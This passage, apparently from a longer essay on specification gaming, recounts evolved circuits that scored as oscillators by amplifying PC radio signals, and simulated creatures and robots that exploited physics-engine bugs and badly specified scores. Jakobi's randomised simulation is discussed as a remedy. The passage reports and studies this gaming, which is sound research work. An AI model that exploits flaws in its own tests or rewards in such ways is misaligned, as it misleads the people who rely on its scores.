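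The computer didn't record the waveform itself. The output first went through a frequency-to-voltage converter, a device that gives out a steady voltage in proportion to the frequency of the signal coming in, provided that the signal is larger than 10 millivolts. Layzell set the converter so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts, the middle of its range of 0 to 6 volts. The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f > 60 Hz

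fitness = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency over the 20 samples, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies. The constant k is the converter's ratio of voltage to frequency, 0.12 volts per kilohertz.

The last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. It equals f when f is below the target, reaches its maximum of 25 kHz at the target, then falls to zero at 50 kHz. Multiplying by k scales that maximum to 3 volts. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a constant frequency. It is 1 when all 20 samples are equal and shrinks as they spread apart. A circuit that holds exactly 25 kHz therefore scores 3 from the frequency term, plus its amplitude.

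The amplitude term is there because a network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance. Loops of digital gates oscillate readily, but transistors do so only when the voltages and currents around them are within narrow limits. In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation. Random circuits didn't oscillate, so selection had no basis for favoring one over another. He then rewarded any output amplitude, even if it was just noise. An oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back to its input, so circuits that amplify noise are a sensible starting point, but they also amplify any other signal that reaches their input.

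### One stray signal that Layzell expected

One of Layzell's precautions against false readings concerned *aliasing*, the error in which a device samples a fast signal too rarely and records a slower one, as when a spinning wheel seems to turn slowly on film. Other researchers had met this problem in the same task. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports circuits evolved on FPGAs that closely matched their target frequencies by aliasing a harmonic, a multiple of the frequency wanted. Layzell's converter, placed between the circuit and the computer, measured the frequency before any sampling, so a circuit could not score by aliasing.

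The 60 Hz limit in the score kept circuits from earning credit for frequency by merely picking up mains hum, the faint signal that power lines induce in nearby electronics. In Britain, the hum has a frequency of 50 Hz.

In practice the limit changed the score very little. Without it, a steady 50 Hz hum would have received 50/25,000 of the frequency term, or 0.2 percent. A circuit that amplified hum could still score on the amplitude term, with or without the limit. The experiment was protected from hum mainly because 50 Hz is far from the 25,000 Hz target. A stray signal near the target could score well on frequency, and nothing in the score excluded one.

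### Ten oscillators, and some radios

Layzell ran the search 20 times, and ten runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1 percent of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies. The FPGA circuits of 1999 had also come close to their target frequencies, but only with the help of aliasing.

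Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn good scores. They don't say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended this way.

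An invented example shows how an unstable signal could do so well. The figures are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from the experiment. Suppose that a stray signal measures 24 kHz on average, and that the lowest of the 20 samples is 0.8 times the highest. The frequency term is then

k · 0.8 · (25 − 1) = k · 19.2,

compared with k · 25 for a perfect oscillator. The circuit earns about 77 percent of the frequency term without producing any oscillation of its own. If the amplitude is in volts, like the converter's output, a 30-millivolt signal adds only 0.03 to a frequency score of 2.3. So the amplitude term contributed almost nothing to the final score of a radio circuit. It mattered earlier in the run, when it allowed amplifiers to outscore the rest of the population before any of them had a usable frequency.

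Part of the problem was that the test lasted only two milliseconds. That is enough for 50 cycles at 25 kHz, but a slowly drifting signal can look constant in that time. A longer test would have spread f_min and f_max further apart and lowered the scores of these circuits, though a circuit that relayed a steady radio signal could still have earned full marks for as long as the transmitter stayed on. To rule out such circuits, Layzell would have needed to shield the board or test them somewhere with different stray signals.

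### A track for an aerial and an open switch for an input

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, which lets almost no current through. An aerial collects so little energy that an input with lower impedance would drain the signal away. The evolved circuits got both from parts other than their transistors. Copper tracks printed on the motherboard acted as the aerial, and they led to an open programmable switch, which provided the high impedance.

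An open switch on this board had a large but finite impedance of at least 100 megohms, about two million times that of a closed one. A transistor connected through an open switch can respond to a tiny voltage on the track without drawing significant current from it.

The evidence for the high impedance came from a test on the circuits that did not oscillate. In many of them, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person touched earth. An electrometer, which detects electric charge while drawing hardly any current, behaves the same way. A person usually carries some static charge, and a high-impedance input responds to it from a distance.

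The hand test shows that the board could provide inputs sensitive enough to pick up radio signals. The evidence that the PCs were the source is less complete. The paper states that they generated the signals, but it introduces the amplification with "it seems" and describes no experiment with the PCs switched off. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002), a *New Scientist* article, reports that the researchers identified the long track as the aerial only after exhaustive testing.

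Bird told Graham-Rowe that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that let a circuit pick up radio frequencies. This would fit the scoring method, because selection for amplitude had already filled the population with amplifiers, and an amplifier needs only one new connection to a suitable track to become a receiver.

An editing error later gave the researchers credit for the aerial. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a 2003 article by Bird, Layzell and colleagues in the journal *Leonardo*, described the aerial and the high impedance with the words "We achieved this", as if the researchers had designed them. The journal had introduced the mistake in its final editing, and it published a correction that replaced "We" with "The circuits".

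Other accounts present the radio as the result of the whole experiment. Graham-Rowe's article describes a clear winner that turned out to be a radio and omits the ten runs that produced oscillators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that Bird and Layzell set the task to test whether evolution could exploit unmodelled properties of hardware, but in the 2002 paper Layzell gives the practical reason of avoiding capacitors. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) is closer to the original and describes a few circuits that worked as intended and one that acted as a radio.

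### Circuits that needed an oscilloscope or a particular loading order

Other circuits on the motherboard also depended on things that nobody had thought of as parts of the circuit. In his first experiments, Layzell evolved a NOT gate, which should give a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. The program applied 50 low and 50 high inputs in random order and measured the output five times for each. The score was

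(1/5) × (Σ v over the low inputs − Σ v over the high inputs),

where v is the sum of the five readings in millivolts. With a supply of 2.8 volts, a perfect gate would score 140,000.

When Layzell started from random designs, nothing scored reliably above zero for about 2,000 generations. Within another 50 generations, the search found a nearly perfect gate, which scored about 133,000. The circuit did not use the 0-volt line, so it seemed to have no return path for current and should not have worked. The current was returning through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output, whose 10-megohm input resistance was low enough for this circuit. The gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

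The researchers confirmed this in a simulation, where the gate also worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The dependence was limited to the oscilloscope, since the gate scored almost the same when Layzell replaced the transistors with others. He had built the motherboard to make evolved circuits easier to measure, but the oscilloscope used to measure this gate had become part of the circuit.

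Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Layzell was using good laboratory power supplies with extensive filtering, but unplugging the iron apparently sent a tiny disturbance through the supply. When the computer reloaded the same design, it worked whether the iron was on or off.

A circuit also failed to oscillate if the computer set its switches in a different order, even though the final settings were the same, so the settings alone did not fully describe the design. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a charge that built up only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. If so, the circuit had two possible states, oscillating and not oscillating, and both the loading order and the soldering iron affected which one it entered.

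The ten successful oscillators also depended on their individual transistors. When the researchers swapped these for others of the same type, the output frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Ordinary manufacturing variation could explain a change that large. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor he used in his first NOT gates. Its current gain, the factor by which it multiplies a small current, is typically 350 but can be anywhere from 200 to 800. Engineers allow for this by designing amplifiers that need only a minimum gain, which takes about four times as many external components. Layzell's score did not measure tolerance for different transistors, because every test used the same ten transistors.

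A 30 percent shift would take a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. By the formula above, even a perfectly steady signal at either frequency gets 70 percent of the frequency term, less than the invented radio circuit got with its 24 kHz signal. So a real oscillator with new transistors could score below a radio receiver on the same test.

Bird and Layzell found it hard to explain how the oscillators worked. A typical one did not use beat frequencies, in which two fast oscillations with slightly different frequencies combine to give a slow one. Thompson had found that mechanism in an earlier oscillator that he evolved in simulation. Bird and Layzell simulated their circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected to find on the board, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They suspected that the programmable switches, which they could probe only from outside, were responsible.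 They had identified the component missing from their simulation of the NOT gate and could add it, but they did not know what to add for the oscillators.

Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers sometimes powered circuits through a faulty wire by mistake, and that many of the most promising circuits stopped working once the wire was repaired. FPGA oscillators also changed when researchers moved them. *Evolution in Materio* describes one that ran at a slightly different frequency on another chip. Its output was a saw-tooth wave between 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5 volts, instead of the square wave engineers would expect from a digital chip. The transistors were evidently working partway between on and off.

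### A device that built its own sensor

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. Their 2002 paper, which is mainly about sensors, presents the radio as a rare case of a machine acquiring a sense its designers had not given it.

Bird and Layzell compare this with the evolution of the mammalian ear. In fish, a bone that was once part of the gill apparatus later propped the jaw. In land animals, the same bone began to transmit vibrations while still giving support, and it gradually became finer and better suited to transmitting them. The other two bones of the mammalian middle ear came from the jaw. Natural selection reused existing bones, with no ear planned in advance. Copper tracks meant for wiring became an aerial in much the same way. Bird and Layzell think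 that evolving circuits on real hardware, without the usual design rules, is closer to the ear's evolution than to ordinary engineering.

They claim that only one earlier device had done this. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it attracted more current and grew further, while threads that carried no current dissolved. The total current was limited, so a growing thread left less for the others.

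Pask trained the system by supplying more current whenever its output was what he wanted. The extra current helped threads grow but did not control where or how. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, so any of these could affect which structures received more current. In about half a day, Pask grew an "ear" that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew other systems that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

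Bird and Layzell find that both devices exist in the physical world, are made of parts without fixed functions, and have parts that respond to many kinds of stimulus. They call such devices *epistemically autonomous*, Peter Cariani's term for systems that construct their own sensors and so determine what they can detect about the world. Bird and colleagues compare a machine's basic elements to letters of the alphabet. An ordinary learning machine can form new words from the letters its designers supplied, while an epistemically autonomous one can add letters.

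The comparison with Pask's work works better for the materials than for the results. Pask wanted a device that responded to sound, and his system received current only when its output differed between the two tones. The radio circuits scored by passing on a signal from outside. They had something that could serve as a sensor, but nothing in the test required them to respond to changes in that signal. Bird made a more modest claim to Salon, calling the radio an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid example that helps people think about a problem.

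### Why nobody can list every channel in advance

Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and can include only the parts of the environment they think are relevant, because simulating everything would take too long. A simulated circuit can combine these influences in surprising ways, but unlike a circuit on a physical board, it can't use a radio wave that nobody thought to include.

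One reply is that a simulation could offer many stimuli and let evolution discover one that no earlier design had used, giving the circuit a new sensor. Bird and Layzell answer that choosing from the experimenter's finite list is different from constructing a sensor. They adapt the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that an environment can be divided into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and only the presence of an organism shows which divisions matter. Similarly, what counts as a stimulus depends on the device that responds to it, so there is no complete list of stimuli to copy into a program.

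The argument is convincing for outside influences. Layzell had in effect made a short list of stray signals for his own experiment, which included mains hum but not radiation from PCs. It is less clear that simulations can never produce anything new. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether a purely computational process can generate new basic elements. Simulators also have rounding errors and bugs that their programmers did not list, and a search can exploit them.

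Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, writes that researchers have done little to evolve physical sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because a robot's sensor hardware can't really change. He proposes giving a robot a broad set of extra sensors and letting software search for a useful interpretation of their signals. One candidate is an electric-field sensor that covers frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. A robot with this sensor could discover uses for radio signals that its designers had not foreseen, but only within that frequency range.

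If no list of stray influences can be complete, an engineer cannot make a physical test safe by excluding them one at a time. This is another reason to vary the conditions, as Thompson proposed to do with his ten chips. Bird and Layzell accept that circuits that depend on particular conditions do not always generalise, and note that organisms in stable environments specialise in a similar way. They are reluctant to restrict the search, because the restrictions that make circuits more predictable also rule out unconventional designs such as the radio.

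### What Layzell wanted and what he measured

The oscillator experiment aimed to evolve a circuit that generated a steady 25 kHz signal from its own power supply, without capacitors. The fitness score added the output's amplitude to a term for how close to 25 kHz and how constant its frequency appeared, measured over 2 milliseconds on one board with one set of transistors. Some evolved circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which reached the transistors through the board's copper tracks and an open switch.

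The radio circuits visibly fell short of G because their signal was weak and its frequency fluctuated. Even a perfectly steady signal would have fallen short, because it came from another machine and would presumably disappear when someone switched that machine off. Thompson's tone discriminator also relied on stray physics, but it did the job he wanted, whereas these circuits amplified an outside signal instead of generating their own. Lohn told Salon that some engineers don't mind what is inside a box as long as it does what they need, but Layzell's score didn't measure whether a box would still work in another room.

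The same score on the same board also produced ten oscillators that met the target, so M did not always lead away from G. These ten generated their own signal, but they kept their frequency only with the transistors they had evolved with. If G requires a circuit that others could build from the same kinds of parts, these oscillators missed it too, because they relied on small differences between transistors and stray properties of the switches.

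## Virtual creatures that exploited errors in simulated physics

Thompson and Layzell tested their circuits on physical hardware, so the stray effects that raised the scores were real. In a simulation, a design's score can depend on forces that don't exist in the physical world. A design that scores well only because the simulation departs from real physics or contains a bug is a *simulator exploit*. Some of the best-known examples are virtual creatures that Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved in the early 1990s.

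### Bodies and controllers that evolved together

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred creatures made of blocks by the hundred for swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for a green cube. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures with hand-designed bodies, but Sims let the body and its controller evolve together.

A creature's genes form a graph. Each node specifies a block's size, the type of joint that attaches it, and how far the joint can bend. Connections between nodes specify where the blocks attach. A node can connect to itself or several times to the same neighbour, so one description can produce a chain of segments or a row of identical legs. Each node also contains a smaller graph of artificial neurons. These take signals from sensors for joint angle, contact and light, process them with functions such as sums, products and oscillators,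 and send the results to the joints as muscle forces.

Sims typically used a population of 300, and a run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other places. Each survivor's number of offspring was proportional to its score, whereas Thompson had based the odds of reproducing on rank. Under Sims's rule, a creature that scored ten times as high as another survivor left ten times as many offspring, so a bug that produced absurd speeds could spread through the population quickly.

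Each test lasted about ten seconds of simulated time, divided into short steps. In each step, the program calculated the forces on every block, updated the speeds and positions, looked for blocks that had hit each other or the ground, and added forces to push them apart. Sims warned in both of his 1994 papers on the creatures that any energy leak, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He thought this was an amusing way to debug a physics program, but not necessarily a practical one. His web page also mentions a reel of "bloopers" showing creatures that scored by cheating in unexpected ways.

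### Swimmers that twitched

For swimming, Sims switched off gravity and added a drag force on every moving surface. He scored each creature on the speed of its centre of mass, measured by distance from the starting point so that swimming in circles earned less. He gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that one initial push was not enough.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method to calculate motion. This worked well at ordinary speeds, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them energy with no physical source and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

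A standard textbook example shows why twitching could pay. It is an illustration and does not reproduce Sims's code. Take a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, with position x, speed v and angular frequency ω, so that a larger ω means a faster swing. The explicit form of Euler's method takes the speed and acceleration at the start of a step of length Δt and treats them as constant until the end of it:

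x_new = x + v · Δt

v_new = v − ω² · x · Δt.

While the part swings outward, the spring's pull grows during the step, but the method uses the weaker pull from the start of the step and slows the part too little. While the part swings inward, the pull weakens during the step, but the method uses the stronger starting value and speeds the part up too much. Both errors add energy. For each unit of mass the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new position and speed gives

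E_new = E · (1 + (ωΔt)²).

With Δt = 0.01 seconds, a slow part with ω = 1, which takes about six seconds to swing back and forth, multiplies its energy by 1.0001 at each step. After one second, or 100 steps, it has gained about 1 percent, too little to notice. A fast part with ω = 20, which swings about three times a second, multiplies its energy by 1.04 at each step, so its energy grows about fiftyfold in one second. The error is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a part that swings 20 times as fast gains energy at about 400 times the rate.

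Drag would remove some of this energy from a creature, and its muscles would add more, so the figures for Sims's swimmers would have been different. But a swinging limb pushes against the simulated water, so a limb with this extra energy can push the whole body along.

Another of Sims's rules may help explain why the twitching parts were small. He made a muscle's maximum strength proportional to the cross-sectional area of the parts it joined, while mass grew with volume. A part with half the length, width and height has a quarter of the strength but an eighth of the mass, so its muscle can give it at least twice the acceleration. Small parts were therefore the easiest to move fast enough for the error to matter.

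Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched the bug but don't describe how. The simulator in his published work uses a different method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly. This was presumably the patch. Shortening the step alone would have been a weaker fix, because in the example above, halving it still lets the fast part gain about sevenfold in a second.

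### Jumpers that hit themselves

Sims scored jumping by either the maximum or the average height of the creature's lowest part during the test. Some creatures scored well because of a bug in the collision code. If two of a creature's own parts touched at their corners in a certain way, the simulator threw the whole creature into the air. In some runs, creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly.

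A real animal can't lift itself by striking its own body, because the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces. Sims corrected the collision code, and the published version goes back and shortens the time step whenever two parts would otherwise overlap by more than a small tolerance.

After Sims fixed these errors, evolution with the same scores produced creatures that obeyed the simulated laws of motion. Some swam with paddles, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some crawled like inchworms, and others hopped or shuffled on the corners of their blocks. Several simple jumpers also evolved, though they were less varied.

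### Soft robots that shrank to a few cells

Nearly twenty years later, a heuristic meant to save computing time caused a similar problem. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots made of soft cubes, usually within a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Some cubes rhythmically swelled and shrank by 20 percent, like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. Each robot was scored on how far its centre of mass moved in ten of these cycles. Each run bred a population of 30 for 1,000 generations.

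Cheney's paper describes robots that gallop, bounce and creep, but the exploit appears in a later collection by Lehman and colleagues, to which Cheney contributed. The simulator estimated the time step it needed from the number of cells in the robot. It treated large robots as less stable and gave them short steps, while small robots got long ones. The search therefore produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

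A longer time step helps the robot because its cells can sink further between checks. In a made-up example, a cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre between checks if each step lasts a thousandth of a second, and up to 1 centimetre if each lasts a hundredth. If the corrective force works like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step returns up to a hundred times as much energy. The robot gains this energy without doing the work of compressing the spring.

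In Sims's simulator, a creature could exploit an error that was the same for the whole population. In Cheney and colleagues' simulator, accuracy depended on the robot, so robots that inherited a small body could also be simulated less accurately. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Raising the minimum size limits the designs that the search can consider, while the other two changes correct the simulator.

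To see how robots adapted to different pressures, Cheney and colleagues also ran the search with a penalty on size. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 possible cells was credited with only 60 percent of the distance it travelled. This penalty would have made the exploit easier to reach, because it favours small bodies even in a perfect simulator and so would already have been moving the population towards the sizes at which the long time step appears. Cheney and colleagues do not say whether the exploit first turned up in those runs.

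### Game robots that walked up walls

*NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or NERO, is a 2005 video game in which a player trains a team of robots that evolve while the game is running. The game encourages players to put walls in the robots' way to teach the robots to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up a wall and over it. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine that NERO runs on.

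Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula used to score these robots. It presumably credited a robot for getting past the wall by any route, since walking over the wall was otherwise no better than walking around it. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to go around the wall.

### Falling over, standing tall and turning upside down

Some of the strangest creatures obeyed the simulated physics. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second test. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, instead of legs. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

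Falling over is a good strategy because a taller body travels farther as it falls. If a rigid pole 4 metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves 2 metres sideways, for an average speed of 0.2 metres per second over a 10-second test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs muscles or coordination. Legs are useless until several parts work together, so a search that proceeds by small improvements finds the pole first.

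Sims kept the score the same but changed the start of the test. The program first ran each creature without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, so a tall creature had already fallen before its speed was measured. He took the same precaution in the contests over the green cube, where two creatures started on opposite sides and the one closer to the cube at the end scored higher. He also placed a slanting plane over each starting zone, so that a taller creature had to start further back and could not win by falling onto the cube.

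Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague had similar trouble with jumping in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were the jumpers he wanted, about 15 centimetres tall and jumping about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally the search produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

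Krčah therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he found that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which left the foot high in the air. Lehman and colleagues report no further fix.

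Sims's jumping score may have avoided both problems. If its "lowest part" means whichever part is nearest the ground at each moment, a tower scores nothing for standing, and an upside-down pole scores nothing while its head is on the floor. Krčah's second score tracked one block throughout the test, and that block could rise while the rest of the creature came down.

The tall creatures would also have scored well in a perfect simulator, since a real pole falls over too. More accurate physics would not have stopped them, so Sims and Krčah had to change what the test measured or how it began. Sims dealt with the twitching swimmers by making the physics more accurate and had no reason to change the score. Lehman and colleagues accordingly list the two groups under separate headings, the swimmers as bugs that evolution exposed and the tall creatures as badly specified fitness functions.

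### What noise did to simulated robots

All of these patches came after somebody watched a winning creature and noticed a problem. Researchers who wanted to put evolved controllers into real robots needed protection against errors they had not yet noticed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. But testing every design on a real robot was slow. One such experiment took 65 hours to run 100 generations and evolve a robot that could move around without collisions.

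One suggestion was to add random noise to the simulation so that controllers could not rely on its fine details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this at the University of Sussex (*Noise and The Reality Gap*, 1995) with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a detailed simulation from measurements of the real robot, then evolved controllers in it to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. They used no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level and loaded the evolved controllers into the robot.

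The researchers scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour, then averaged the scores.

| Task | Noise in the simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
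| Approaching the lamp | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Approaching the lamp | as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Approaching the lamp | double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best match in both tasks. The researchers gave the marks using their own judgment, and each average covers only five controllers, so small differences mean little and the failures are more informative.

In the simulation without noise, one controller avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the arena indefinitely. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. The controller was also blind on one side, and the robot eventually hit things.

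Noise was meant to discourage simulator exploits, but with double noise, a controller could come to depend on the extra noise itself. One steered towards the lamp using two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensor readings fell just below the threshold. In simulation, the extra noise sometimes pushed both readings over it, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. This controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for its match with reality.

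### Jakobi's remedy: make the untrustworthy parts unreliable

The extra noise was present in every test, so a controller could rely on it. To address this failure, Jakobi (1997) proposed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* to change the simulation from one trial to the next and score each controller on several trials.

His method first divides the simulation into two parts. The *base set* consists of the interactions between robot and world that the designer has modelled on reality and that are enough for the task. Everything else is an *implementation aspect*, which the program needs to run but which has no counterpart in the real world.

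1. Vary every implementation aspect from trial to trial, by so much that a controller can score consistently only if it ignores them.
2. Vary the base set from trial to trial as well, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong, so that a controller has to tolerate small errors.

A controller that scores well on every trial in a randomised simulator should depend only on things that are roughly true of the real robot, so the simulation itself can be crude. Jakobi's idea resembles Thompson's ten-chip test. Researchers who train robots with learning algorithms later adopted randomised simulators too.

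Jakobi's first test used a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards the same side at the junction, so its controller needed some form of memory. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. The simulated robot went down one endless corridor, and after a certain distance the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another, so the simulation didn't need to include a T-maze.

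The base set covered how the robot moves, how its infrared sensors respond to a straight wall, and how its light sensors tell bright from dim. This model was accurate almost everywhere, because the infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres. The main error was at the junction, where the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it and the real one would have the opening it had just come through. Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall useless by having the sensors facing it return their highest values in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimetres, the length of the lit section between 2 and 12 centimetres, the distance to the junction, and the robot's starting angle.

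In the second test, a camera-equipped robot mounted on a gantry at Sussex had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. Jakobi reports that in both experiments the controllers that scored reliably in simulation behaved very robustly on the real robots, even though conditions in the second were extremely noisy. He counted a transfer as successful if the robot did the task, even when its movements differed from those in simulation. This standard is looser than the close match he and his colleagues had looked for in 1995, but it suits the goal of building a working robot.

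Jakobi acknowledges that the method has limits. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. The method protects against errors of unknown size, but only where the designer suspects them. The hardest step is identifying the implementation aspects, since many are subtle by-products of the way the program works. For example, a designer may know that a sensor returns values between 0 and 13 but not how they are distributed, and a controller can come to rely on whatever pattern the programmer happened to choose.

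Sims's twitching swimmers are a useful test of the idea, although Jakobi did not discuss them. If Sims had kept Euler's method and only varied the step length from trial to trial, twitching would still have helped, because the explicit method adds energy at every step length. Jakobi's condition is that the random versions must have nothing in common that a controller could exploit. Sims could have met it by switching at random to implicit Euler, which uses the speed and acceleration at the end of the step and divides the energy by the factor that the explicit method multiplies it by, 1 + (ωΔt)². The energy of the fast part in the earlier example would then be multiplied by fifty in some trials and divided by fifty in others.

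Even this might not be enough if the score were a plain average. A gain of 50 in one trial and a fall to 1/50 in another still average about 25, far more than a swimmer that doesn't exploit the error and whose energy stays at 1. An engineer would need to cap each trial's score or use the score from the worst trial. The T-maze avoided the problem because its score had a maximum, so success in one trial could not make up for failures in the rest.

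### What the designers wanted

In these experiments, M was a speed, height or distance that the simulator calculated. For the twitching swimmers, self-striking jumpers, soft robots and wall-walkers, the unmodelled channel was free energy or an impossible movement caused by a program error. For the tall creatures, it was their height at the start of the test. Sims and Krčah had modelled gravity correctly but had not considered that a body could score by being tall.

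G depends on what the creatures are for. Sims wanted to produce interesting and believable motion for computer graphics, where an error matters if it looks wrong. His model of water leaves out the water's own movement, so all his swimmers, including those he was proud to publish, relied on false physics. He knew this and considered the model good enough for realistic-looking swimming. Twitching was unacceptable because a viewer could see that it was impossible. The robots in NERO also had to be convincing only inside a game, but a wall they could walk over was no longer an obstacle for the player to use.

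For someone who wants a physical robot, G is what the real machine does, and simulation errors that no viewer would notice can ruin it. Sims suggested that future researchers might restrict the genes to creatures that could be built, in the hope that the best simulated ones would also work in reality. If built, swimmers that had evolved in his simplified water might have failed. The Khepera controller that turned through exact right angles could have circled its arena forever in an animation, but the real robot hit the obstacles.

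## Engineering and physics models broken at their edges

Unlike Sims, engineers and physicists usually want an answer that holds outside the model, such as a program that stops a real aircraft or a molecule that could exist. Evolutionary searches have given them answers that got excellent scores in the model but were useless outside it. In the best documented case, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft.

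### Stopping an aircraft with a cable

An aircraft that has to stop on a short runway can catch a cable with a hook. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) uses a system in which the cable pulls tape off two drums and a computer decides how hard the brakes press on them. Feldt wanted many different programs for this job, because a critical system can run several at once and follow the majority, which hides a fault in one program if the others don't share it. Paying several teams to write the programs is expensive, so he tried evolving them.

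Each candidate was a formula built from arithmetic operations and, in some runs, extra functions such as the exponential. Every 10 metres it took in measurements such as the length of cable already out and the speed of the drums, and set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. Feldt adapted the requirements from a US Air Force specification. As Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), lists them, a program had to:

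- stop the aircraft as near as possible to 275 metres, and always before 335 metres;
- keep the force in the cable and tape below 360 kilonewtons;
- keep the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g;
- keep the pull on the hook below what the aircraft's structure can take, a limit that the specification gives for a number of masses and speeds.

The aircraft weighed between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. A pressure that barely slows a heavy bomber can injure the pilot of a light jet, but the program was not given the aircraft's mass and had to infer it from how the drums behaved.

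Feldt added up each program's penalties over 25 simulated landings, so a perfect program scored zero. If an aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80 percent of the maximum penalty for that requirement. The remaining 20 percent depended on how fast the aircraft was still going, so a program that had nearly stopped it ranked above one that had hardly braked. The other requirements had similar penalties. The simulator calculated position, speed and forces every 62.5 milliseconds. Feldt knew that it left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretch of the tape.

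### A perfect score almost at once

Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

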